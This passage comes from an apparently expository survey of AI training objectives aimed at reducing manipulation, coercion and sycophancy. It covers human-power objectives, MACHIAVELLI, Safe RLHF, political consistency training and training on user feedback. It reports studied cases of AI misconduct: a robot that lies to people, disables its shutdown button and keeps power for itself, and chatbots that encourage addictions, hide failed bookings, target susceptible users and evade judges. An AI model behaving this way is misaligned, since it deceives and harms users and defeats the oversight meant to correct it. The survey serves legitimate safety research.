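The list of goals matters too. If a goal says only that Ana keeps all her money, a fine of one cent removes as much power as one that ruins her. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the measure becomes distorted when some goals are broader than others or come in many more variations. In an appendix, they suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. That removes the designer's choice of goals but leaves the choice of how finely to divide the world into states. (The long-term objective would catch some of the difference between the two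 fines, since a ruined person has fewer options later.)

### Harmful behaviour the objective could reward

Heitzig and Potham themselves describe situations in which lying would increase human power. In one, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching her goal. If only one does, she has a 1/3 chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. Each person does best by refusing if she expects the other to cooperate, and by cooperating if she expects the other to refuse. When both have accurate beliefs, one therefore cooperates and has a 1/3 chance, while the other refuses and is certain to succeed.

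The robot can improve on this by convincing each of them that the other will refuse. Both then cooperate, and each has a chance of 3/4. At ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1, the robot's loss, which is the sum of 1/V² over the two people, falls from 1 + 9 = 10 to about 3.6. Heitzig and Potham say that the higher total might justify the manipulation. As a remedy, they also propose penalising the gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what the robot predicts. This brings back a penalty whose weight has to be chosen. It also wouldn't cover the lie about Ana's door, because that lie is about a cupboard and not another person's behaviour.

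The robot may also refuse to be switched off. Destroying it would permanently remove the help it provides, so in most of the cases analysed it disables a "destroy" button, though it usually leaves a pause button working. In one calculation, a person's baseline power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot then leaves the pause button on only if the chance that she presses it at each step is below about 1 in 11. Someone who often wanted to pause the robot would therefore be unable to, and the robot would have more reason to disable the button the more she depended on its help.

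To reduce people's dependence on the robot, Heitzig and Potham propose making it plan as if it might break down or become corrupted at any time. It would then gain less from arrangements that stop working without it. This might also weaken its reason to disable the pause button, by narrowing the gap between what people can do with and without its help, but they have not tested this.

A robot that increases people's power may gain more power than they do. Heitzig and Potham imagine it opening boxes of switches, most with labels only the robot can read. It hands over the switches people can use, because this increases their power, and keeps the rest because handing those over would waste time. Heitzig and Potham find it debatable whether this is a problem if people gain power too. A designer worried about later misuse would probably think it is, because the formula doesn't penalise the robot's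 power.

They call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail, including the robot's learned model of the world. A "convenient" but inaccurate model could represent people as having abilities they lack, so the robot would score well without helping them.

### Having options and owning one's values

Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two parts of autonomy, agency and authenticity. Agency is the ability to act on one's beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options. Losing opportunities, freedom or competence reduces it. Authenticity means that one's beliefs and values are one's own and not the product of manipulation or other distorting influences. Deception also threatens authenticity, as does the tendency to adapt one's preferences to whatever is available.

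Heitzig and Potham's measure of agency ignores which goal a person has, so it doesn't penalise honest persuasion, but it doesn't register manipulation of that person's desires either. Suppose the system in Ana's house plays on her fear of insects until she no longer wants to go into the garden. Her power remains 1 bit, because both doors are open, she knows where they lead, and she would still reach the garden if she wanted to. It would also remain 1 bit if a friend persuaded her with good reasons that the street was more interesting. Bob, the invented user who becomes a conspiracy theorist, might likewise keep all his options.

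Rewarding an agent for keeping people's options open penalises only some deception. A lie about a door reduces what Ana can achieve, so a measure that includes her beliefs can capture it. But the score doesn't change if a lie alters what she values without making her worse at reaching any goal.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, treats people as disempowered when they don't perceive the world accurately, or don't judge and act according to their own values. A loss of skill counts only if it affects one of these. For example, an assistant that does all of someone's bookkeeping exactly as she wishes may leave her unable to do it herself. That would reduce her power in Heitzig and Potham's sense if the assistant might one day stop working, but it wouldn't count as disempowerment in the study.

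Prunkl takes a test of authenticity from the philosopher John Christman, who regards a desire as authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. Establishing whether a system manipulates its users therefore requires giving them the opportunity to reflect and then asking whether they endorse their decisions. Watching their behaviour or counting reachable states can't replace this. A weakness of the test is that Alice might pass it, because she ends up endorsing her assistant's influence on her diet.

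### When people choose to have fewer options

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a user's options need to be measured separately, even when an assistant does what she intends. They reason that people's intentions depend partly on their surroundings, which increasingly include AI systems. A system that tries to satisfy intentions can therefore succeed by changing them, and eventually the easiest solution is to make them narrower and more predictable. Evolution has not given people reliable protection against this, because they can still feel in control after they have lost it.

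The paper supports its argument with simulations in which truthful, non-coercive systems recommend actions to simple learning agents standing in for people. Small random biases in the recommendations could grow and narrow the agents' choices. When a system could affect the agents' values, it changed their goals drastically even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. These results show that agency can shrink without deception or threats. They don't establish that intent-aligned systems necessarily converge on this outcome, since real people have friends, institutions and habits that a simple learning agent lacks.

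Mitelut and colleagues argue that the loss of agency needs its own penalty, because a person's agency shouldn't depend on what she happens to intend. This is their answer to an objection they expect, that a sensible assistant already treats agency as part of what its user wants. They suggest that fixed limits on how much a system may influence people's values could serve as a safeguard.

However, people often have good reasons to give up options, as when they marry, take a religious vow or block gambling sites on their own computers. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, and an assistant that always protected her options would have to ignore that instruction. Prunkl lists this paternalism, a well-intentioned infringement of someone's autonomy against her will, among the threats to agency.

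Heitzig and Potham's robot partly respects such choices. When a person asks it to do something irreversible, it may ask for confirmation, because the request could be a mistake and waiting keeps the choice open. In an example where the person makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, the robot asks once under the 2026 formula and then obeys, because never obeying would deprive her of the option altogether.

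The robot is much stricter when a choice would remove nearly all her later options. In another example, it can give her a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes almost all the others. With a baseline power of 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that she takes it at each step is below about one in a million. Most people would approve of caution about a coma, but the formula ignores why she wants the pill, so it would treat a considered decision not to go on living in pain the same as an impulse.

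Heitzig and Potham suggest one compromise, which is to use power as a limit instead of a goal. A robot could assist its user in the ordinary way, provided that the long-term power of people as a whole is not expected to fall. Alice could then have the robot enforce her diet if the effect on people's total power were small enough or the robot made up for it elsewhere.

They also suggest giving more weight to the goals a person actually seems to have, which the robot would learn over time. This would make the robot more useful, but it would also restore an incentive to change the person. Suppose Ana's garden door is stuck, and the robot gives equal weight to her wanting to go into the garden and her wanting to go out to the street. The weighted sum behind her power is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The robot could raise this to 1 by repairing the door or by talking her out of wanting to go into the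 garden.

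## Models penalised by a judge of harmful text

Most of the objectives described so far rely on a model of the person being influenced, such as a forecast of how their tastes would have developed or a list of goals they could reach. Chatbot developers rarely have such a model, but they do have the text the chatbot writes. They can ask people to label samples of it, train a judge model on the labels, and lower the chatbot's score whenever the judge classifies its text as harmful. The judge is given only the text, so the penalty doesn't account for how the text affected its reader.

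### Threats and bribes in text games

In 2023 Pan, Chan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games. In each scene the player reads a description and picks an action, and labels mark which available actions are harmful. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues reproduce the label definitions and rerun the original training method on ten of the games.

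The labels cover 13 kinds of ethical violation. "Manipulation" means controlling or coercing others for personal gain. Its examples are blackmail and bribery, so it combines threats with what Nozick would call offers. Intimidation has no label of its own, but "intending harm" would cover many threats, since it includes any plan or wish to hurt someone if the harm hasn't happened yet. Emotional bullying counts as "non-physical harm".

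The benchmark also measures power and disutility. Power is the sum of the player's physical impact, money, effect on well-being and social influence. Social influence depends on how many characters the player affects and how strongly, so calming a mob could count as much as inciting one. Disutility is the number of scenes in which the player makes others worse off, however slightly.

An agent trained on such a game learns a value Q for each action, which estimates how many points will eventually follow from it. Pan and colleagues added an "artificial conscience", a language model that predicts how immoral, power-seeking and damaging to others an action is. During training it lowers the value of harmful actions:

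Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if the predicted harm of a exceeds a threshold γ

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise

Suppose blackmailing a merchant is worth 14 points and asking him politely is worth 10. With a penalty of λ = 5, blackmail falls to 9 and the agent asks politely. If blackmail were worth 16, the agent would still choose it, because it would score 11 after the penalty. The deduction is the same for a petty bribe and a death threat if both cross the same threshold, though in practice each type of harm has its own weight and threshold.

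Wrongly flagging the polite request removes the protection as completely as missing the threat. If the conscience flags both the blackmail and the request, blackmail is worth 9 and the request 5, so the agent goes back to blackmail.

The table gives some of Mujtaba and colleagues' results. Points are a percentage of those available, and harm scores are relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100.

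| Agent | Points | Manipulation | Intending harm | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 167 | 172 | 142 |
| Trained for points, with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 105 | 114 | 98 |
| Trained for points, half steered by classifiers | 15.6 | 84 | 75 | 79 |
| Fully steered by classifiers | 11.9 | 76 | 47 | 65 |
| Minimises harm using the true labels | 13.1 | 30 | 29 | 34 |

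The conscience reduced manipulation by 37 per cent and the agent's points by only 7 per cent. The agent still manipulated slightly more than one that acts at random, and more than three times as much as one that had access to the labels. Results also varied widely between games. For the agent trained only for points, the manipulation score averaged 167 across the ten games, with a standard deviation of 185, so a few games could account for much of the improvement.

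The two agents steered by classifiers use Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, which leaves the trained agent alone and intervenes when it plays. The chance of picking an action is

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

where P_classifier favours actions that a classifier considers harmless. The table shows α = 0.5 and α = 1. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the conscience in ethical behaviour, but the comparison flatters it. Each of their harm scores comes from an agent steered against that one harm, whereas the conscience had to deal with every harm at once. If all violations count, the conscience agent scores 106 and the half-steered agents average 100, for little more than half the points.

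Steering an agent away from one harm can encourage another. In these games, agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying was often the milder alternative to violence in a scene. Penalising only threats might similarly lead an agent to lie more.

Classifiers can also steer an agent towards harm. When Mujtaba and colleagues used them this way on the agent with the conscience, at α = 0.8, its manipulation score rose from 105 to 144. Training with a penalty therefore offers little protection against someone who controls how the trained agent runs.

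Mujtaba and colleagues report that their manipulation classifier agrees with the human labels 90 per cent of the time and detects 94 per cent of manipulative actions. Judging by the published scores, however, such actions are so rare that only about 9 in every 100 actions it flags are manipulative, and a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99 per cent of the time. The researchers accept the false alarms because they consider missing a violation worse. But under the conscience's formula, a false alarm can be just as bad, depending on the action.

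### A limit on average harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot with two judges. They had noticed that a single rating confuses people when an answer is both useful and harmful, such as a thorough reply to a question about how to become a serial killer. So they had crowdworkers rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe.

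A reward model learns to predict the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, which fix its zero point. Its score C should be positive for an unsafe answer and negative for a safe one, and higher for the more harmful of two answers. Training then has to solve

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

where R is the reward model's score and d is a safety margin. If d is 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

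To enforce the limit, the training process uses a penalty whose weight changes. The chatbot is trained on R − λ · C, and λ is then updated by the rule

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (average C + d)

where α now sets how fast the weight moves. In their second round of training, Dai and colleagues started with λ = 0.5, α = 0.04 and d = 3. Suppose the chatbot's answers have an average cost of −1, which is on the safe side of zero but above the limit. One update then works as follows:

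1. The excess over the limit is −1 + 3 = 2.
2. The logarithm of λ rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04, so λ goes from 0.5 to 0.52.
3. The next training step weights reward by 1/(1 + λ) and cost by λ/(1 + λ), so the cost's share goes from 33.3 to 34.2 per cent.

If the excess stayed at 2, λ would pass 1 after 13 updates, and cost would then count for more than helpfulness. If the average cost instead fell to −5, the excess would be −2, and the first update would lower λ to 0.48.

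A designer can either fix the penalty weight λ and see how much harm results, or set a limit on harm and have training adjust λ to meet it. For the invented user Bob, ten rounds of conspiracy videos score 800 − 10λ, so a fixed weight of 100 protects him by making the score negative. If an advertising deal doubled the value of the videos, they would score 1,600 − 1,000 = 600 and the recommender would show them. Under a limit of, say, two rounds of influence per user, λ would keep rising until it passed 160 and the score became negative.

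Dai and colleagues compared their moving weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high fixed weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of the moving weight in GPT-4's comparisons of the answers.

Because the limit applies to the average cost, a chatbot could stay within it while seriously threatening one user in ten. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 15 average −3. Dai and colleagues began with a limit on every single answer but replaced it with an average because the stricter version is hard to train. A designer who cares about threats would want a limit closer to the original one. λ also starts to fall once the average satisfies the limit, which reduces the pressure to remove the remaining harm.

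According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method called HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and another called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO pursues the same goal through supervised learning. The 2026 paper's own method makes the trade-off while the chatbot is writing, without retraining it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, while *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the moving weight to models that handle more than text.

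### Whether the cost model covers threats

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model even in 2023, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for new prompts that provoked harmful answers. On their test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers considered harmful fell from 53 to 2.5 per cent. Human evaluators also found the final model's answers more helpful than the original model's.

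The cost model correctly classifies an answer as safe or unsafe about 86 per cent of the time, but correctly picks the more harmful of two answers only about 70 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 67 per cent of the safety comparisons, compared with 62 per cent when a single ranking had to cover both helpfulness and safety. For fine distinctions between two answers, the penalty therefore depends on a model whose choices often differ from the labels, and people often disagree about the labels themselves.

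The definition of harm comes from an earlier dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023), which sorts harm into 14 categories, none of which is mental manipulation. Threats come under "violence", with physical harm and incitement, and lying under "non-violent unethical behaviour". The threat to publish Maria's medical records would probably count as a privacy violation. It is less clear where a crowdworker would put an employer's threat to close a factory, or a chatbot that makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off.

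Most of the examples that Dai and colleagues print are questions where a helpful answer would be dangerous or prejudiced, such as what the ideal murder weapon would be. A cost model trained on such data learns to penalise a chatbot for helping someone coerce a third person. The data contains far fewer examples of a chatbot coercing its own user, and Dai and colleagues train only on single exchanges, which leave little room for pressure to build up.

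The list of harms also includes "Controversial topics, politics". A chatbot can reduce its penalty on these topics by saying as little as possible, and a careful non-answer can be slanted if the chatbot gives it to only one side.

### Comparing answers about opposing sides

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, look for that kind of slant. When they asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it wrote a long list of criticisms. Asked to attack Islam, it declined to attack any religion and offered a more limited critique. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, and the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

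Their test has 50 pairs of subjects that hold similar places on the American left and right, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. The researchers ask the model to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is. They use five wordings for each of these four judgements, which makes 1,000 pairs of questions. Two judge models then score the answers.

The first judge measures "sentiment consistency" by comparing both answers to a pair and rating the model's treatment of the subjects as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. Its guide is a list of 38 techniques, including selective quotation, loaded words and doubts about only one side's claims. The second judge measures "helpfulness consistency" by scoring each answer separately for how fully it does what the user asked. Phan and colleagues need both judges because a model could be perfectly even-handed by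 evading every question, but it would be useless.

Training doesn't use these paired comparisons directly. Phan and colleagues took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and asked for a general account of each. For every topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already written two "anchors", one by a pretended left-wing activist and one by a pretended right-wing activist, both trying to appear neutral. A judge places the model's answer on a scale from 1, as slanted as the left anchor, to 5, as slanted as the right one. It also rates the answer's substance from 0 to 2. The reward is the product of the two:

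reward = r_bias · r_substance

The balance factor r_bias is 4 at the midpoint, 2 one step away and 1 at either end. The substance factor is 3 for an answer that reaches a real conclusion, 1 for an answer that avoids taking a position, and 0 for an empty or broken answer. A balanced answer therefore scores 12 if it reaches a real conclusion and 4 if it avoids taking a position. A substantive answer that leans slightly to one side scores 6, so the model does better by leaning slightly than by avoiding a position.

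Another 500 prompts ask how good or how bad something on the left or right is. For these, the reward depends only on helpfulness and ranges from −4 for gibberish to 2 for a well-supported answer that addresses strong objections. A refusal gets −2 whichever side it favours, which pushes the model towards treating both sides alike.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and used GPT-5.5 to judge the results.

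| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with instructions to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The small model overtook all the larger ones, but it was the only one that Phan and colleagues had trained to do well on these measures. Written instructions improved Claude's result on one measure and worsened it on the other by about the same amount. On a separate public test of whether a model helps opposing sides equally, training raised Qwen's score from 82 to 98 per cent, while the best of the other models scored 90 or 91 per cent. This is better evidence than the table because other researchers wrote the questions, though the test still measures the same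 kind of fairness.

Phan and colleagues don't report how often people agree with the judges. They repeated the scoring with judges from four companies, and the trained model had the highest average score every time. But its sentiment consistency was 61.5 per cent according to GPT-5.5 and 45.2 per cent according to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Language models may also share blind spots, so their agreement about which model is best doesn't show that liberal and conservative readers would find its answers fair. The researchers also didn't test whether the slanted answers changed anyone's opinion.

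### What a comparison can detect

A designer can avoid some of the hardest questions about manipulation by comparing answers. She doesn't have to decide how many caveats an honest answer about gun control should contain, or whether a particular caveat is manipulative. She only has to check whether it contains far more caveats than an answer about gun rights. In Phan and colleagues' example, someone who hates cats isn't biased against them if he dislikes all animals equally. Comparisons can also reveal things that no single text contains. For example, rerunning a situation with nobody to deter can separate a threat from a warning.

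Phan and colleagues still need some judgement about manipulation, since their judges work from the list of techniques. Someone also has to decide which subjects are counterparts, such as their pairs of veganism and the carnivore diet, and empathy and logic. If the evidence for one diet is stronger than for the other, equally favourable answers would mislead people about one of them. The list of techniques includes false balance, so the judge has to identify which differences between answers the facts justify.

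The sentiment comparison also misses manipulation that is the same on both sides. Suppose a model is asked to argue against gun control and then against gun rights, and each time it frightens the reader with an invented story about a murdered child. Phan and colleagues instruct the judge to look for asymmetry and to record no bias when the treatment is symmetric, so a judge that followed the instructions should give this pair full marks. Yet they expect a model that adopts the framing of every request to score badly on sentiment consistency, because each answer is manipulative by itself. The helpfulness judge in the same test might also score these answers well, because its instructions count appeals to the reader's fears as a sign of a persuasive answer.

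The training judges are somewhat stricter. The judge that rewards helpfulness withholds the top score from answers in extreme language, which would discourage the crudest scaremongering but not a calm, misleading story. The judge that uses anchors places each answer between two texts written to manipulate, so an answer could reach the midpoint either by avoiding both sets of tricks or by mixing them. Phan and colleagues also warn that lopsided anchors will teach the model a lopsided idea of balance.

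Coercion can be symmetric too. An assistant that threatened to expose both Maria and her rival would be treating them consistently, so a designer would need a separate penalty on threats. That penalty would require the definition that the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

Phan and colleagues suggest that the method could also reduce sycophancy by using one anchor that flatters the user and another that contradicts her. A model trained towards the midpoint should favour neither her opinions nor their opposites. But when the user is right, a good answer agrees with her, so the difficulty with unequal evidence would return.

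## Chat models trained on user approval

Developers can train a chatbot on its own users' reactions, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks, instead of relying on a judge. These ratings cost the developer nothing and show what customers like. But they come from the person the chatbot is talking to, so the chatbot can raise its score by influencing that person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings to see what they would learn, then tried to prevent the harmful behaviour.

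### Four tasks and what the chatbot learned

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talked with simulated users, starting from situations that another model had written. There were about 128,000 of these in all.
2. A language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
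3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples, made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

| Task | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
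|---|---|---|
| Talking about a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advising on a first try at something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
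| Answering political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medicines from the pharmacy to sell. The trained chatbot described this as a temporary loan and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though it often contradicted the model's safety training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does with real users.

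### Singling out susceptible users

Many people who ask for help with an addiction would rate honest advice highly. In a second experiment, only some of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described these susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on it. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, it learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

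A hypothetical example shows why training on user approval can teach a model to encourage only susceptible users. Suppose these users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, honest advice for everyone gets an average rating of 7.90, and encouragement for everyone gets 2.14. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving everyone else honest advice gets 8.02, so training favours this approach by a small margin.

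The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. It learned even faster when the only difference in the notes was that these users liked red and the others liked blue. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with other users. Deleting sensitive labels from user profiles would therefore offer little protection.

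A limit on average harm, like the one in Safe RLHF, could also miss this behaviour, because harm to so few users barely changes the average. Paid raters reduce the problem because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate it, but it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues first mixed examples from public safety datasets into each training round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. As with the Safe RLHF cost model, the examples may not have matched the problem, since a user who wants to hear that her flight is booked isn't asking for anything dangerous.

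They also had a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, veto bad conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried four versions:

- The judge answered a general question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful.
- It answered the same question with a written set of principles to follow.
- It rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded any conversation that scored above 2.
- It used the general question, but the vetoed conversations became examples of what not to do.

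The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. The five-point scale and training on bad examples each had advantages, but these didn't seem to accumulate when the researchers combined the two.

In the booking task, a veto could stop the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to discourage the user from booking, for instance by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This discouragement is harder to detect than the lie, which the user would probably discover when she tried to travel.

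The judge could see the failed booking, and its instructions classed hiding an error from the user as deceptive. It still failed to remove many of the subtler conversations, both in this task and in the one about trying something harmful. With addictions and political questions, it removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

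### Whether standard tests noticed

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. In the first sycophancy test, the model answers 1,070 quiz questions with and without a hint about what the user believes. In the second, it gives feedback on a poem, argument or solution, and the prompts vary in whether the user claims to have written the work or to like it. In the toxicity test, the model completes 400 sentences, 25 times each.

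Training on user ratings often had no effect on these scores. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model in the addiction task scored no differently than before training. Mixing in safety data made models look less harmful on the tests but didn't reduce the harm in that task, so a company that relied on these tests might wrongly conclude that the safety data had worked.

The tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. A judge that reads conversations from the training tasks detects obvious harm better than the tests do, but it still misses subtle nudges. Only the developer has the conversations this judge needs.

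The models' written reasoning was also unreliable. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so a judge that accepted the stated motive would have approved the advice. In one case, its stated reason was that a man three days off methamphetamine needed a small dose to keep his job.

### How preference data come to reward agreement

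Sycophancy is a narrower target than manipulation. If a user makes her opinion clear, a judge can check whether the reply endorses it without estimating how the reply affected her. Companies may also have reason to care about this check. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had become excessively flattering and agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term signals of what users preferred.

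They explain how a modest preference among raters can become a strong habit. A common reward model assumes that the chance a rater prefers one reply to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference))

Suppose a user believes something false, and 73 per cent of the time raters choose a reply that agrees with her over one that corrects her. The model fits this by scoring the agreeing reply one point higher.

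Training then makes high-reward replies more common. In the idealised case, it multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β · reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here β measures how hard training pushes for reward. If p is the share of replies that agreed with the false belief before training, the share afterwards is

p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(β · reward) among agreeing replies and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. Agreement grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. With a one-point advantage, a chatbot that agreed 30 per cent of the time before training agrees 54 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 90 per cent at β = 3. By then, it agrees more often than raters preferred agreement in the first place.

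Choosing among finished replies has a similar effect. If the chatbot drafts four replies and sends the one with the highest reward, it agrees whenever at least one draft does, which happens 76 per cent of the time. The effect is much weaker when the original model almost always gives the same answer. A chatbot that agreed 1 per cent of the time before training would still agree less than 3 per cent of the time at β = 1.

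Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. Removing flattering examples from the data may not solve the problem. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied a method that trains a student model on contrasts between the answers of two teacher models. The student's sycophancy closely followed the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates, although no example contained open flattery. The signal was spread across the dataset, so filtering worked only if it removed a large part of the data.

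### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. They look for a chatbot that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the original model did, but otherwise stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary training. They show that a penalty on agreement produces it. For a single prompt, the size of the penalty follows from the formula above. Subtracting c from the reward of every agreeing reply multiplies m₁ by e^(−β·c), so m₁ becomes equal to m₀ when

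c = (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the example with a one-point advantage, c is 1 at every β.

The right penalty can also depend on how strongly training optimises the model. Suppose replies that correct the user always score 1 point, while replies that agree score 5 one time in ten, perhaps because they are unusually charming, and 0 otherwise. Agreeing replies average only 0.5 points, but a strongly optimised model learns to produce the charming ones, which outscore corrections.

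| β | Agreement after training, starting from 30% | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 0 |
| 1 | 71% | 1.76 |
| 3 | almost 100% | 3.23 |

A designer who tested the reward only under weak optimisation would conclude that it didn't need a penalty. The correction keeps agreement from growing but doesn't reduce it, so a chatbot that endorsed false beliefs 30 per cent of the time before training will still do so at the same rate afterwards.

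### Giving in to pressure and ignoring evidence

A chatbot that never changed its answer would avoid sycophancy, but it would also ignore good evidence. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) therefore train against both giving in to social pressure when the evidence hasn't changed and giving the same answer when the evidence has changed.

One of their questions is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The model reads either evidence in favour, such as a Finnish trial in which recipients kept working, or evidence against, such as a study that found people worked less. The user always supports the policy, but is presented as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. This gives six prompts for each of 800 questions. The researchers also record how the model answers with each set of evidence without pressure from a user.

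A separate language model estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another, and the reward combines five such comparisons. To see what each comparison contributes, Mohsin and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) with that comparison left out.

| Part of the reward | What it encourages | What changed most without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Not contradicting the answer given without pressure | Drift under pressure rose from 0.031 to 0.155 |
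| Context fidelity | Supporting the answer that fits the evidence | Faithfulness to the evidence fell from 0.182 to 0.093 |
| Position consistency | Taking the other side when the evidence is against the user | Difference between answers to opposing evidence fell from 0.421 to 0.243 |
| Agreement penalty | Not hedging or echoing the user's opinion | Generic agreement rose from 0 to 0.287 |
| Factual correctness (mathematics and physics only) | Giving the correct answer | Faithfulness to the evidence fell from 0.182 to 0.152 |

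The different effects suggest that one agreement score couldn't replace all five parts. On the researchers' own test questions, seven models kept their position under pressure slightly more often after training, rising from 96.1 to 97.2 per cent of the time on factual questions and from 94.2 to 96.6 per cent on opinions. Differences this small deserve some caution because the published results aren't fully consistent. For example, one table shows Llama 3.1 becoming steadier on factual questions, while another shows it becoming slightly less steady.

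An outside test gives stronger evidence. The rate of sycophancy when a user suggested a wrong answer fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested, although training had included no prompts of this kind. For Llama 3.1 it fell from 71.5 to 55 per cent, so sycophancy was still common.

Training didn't make Llama 3.1 more resistant to every kind of pressure. The model drifted about as much after training as before on opinion questions where the user had invested years in a position. Mohsin and colleagues also report no improvement when the user's question rested on a doubtful premise or when she wanted moral approval.

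### Adjusting resistance to the conversation

Agreement matters less when someone wants a poem about her cat than when she plans to live on 450 calories a day. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, let the model choose between asking for clarification, going along with the user and objecting. The reward is

w₁ · accuracy − w₂ · questions − w₃ · objections − w₄ · agreement

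Training rewards the model for accuracy when there is a known correct answer. It penalises objections only when the user has expressed no opinion, and agreement only when the user is pushing one. The researchers vary the four weights during training so that the model learns to respond to them. A second component then learns to predict the best weights from the user's message.

In a test with false premises, the model responded to the penalty weights as intended. It began by asking for clarification 72 per cent of the time when questions and agreement were both lightly penalised, and by objecting 84 per cent of the time when both were heavily penalised.

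The next table gives the percentage of answers that followed the user's hint before and after training, on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 44 → 12 | 41 → 8 | 50 → 9 |
| Arithmetic | 56 → 14 | 47 → 9 | 55 → 11 |
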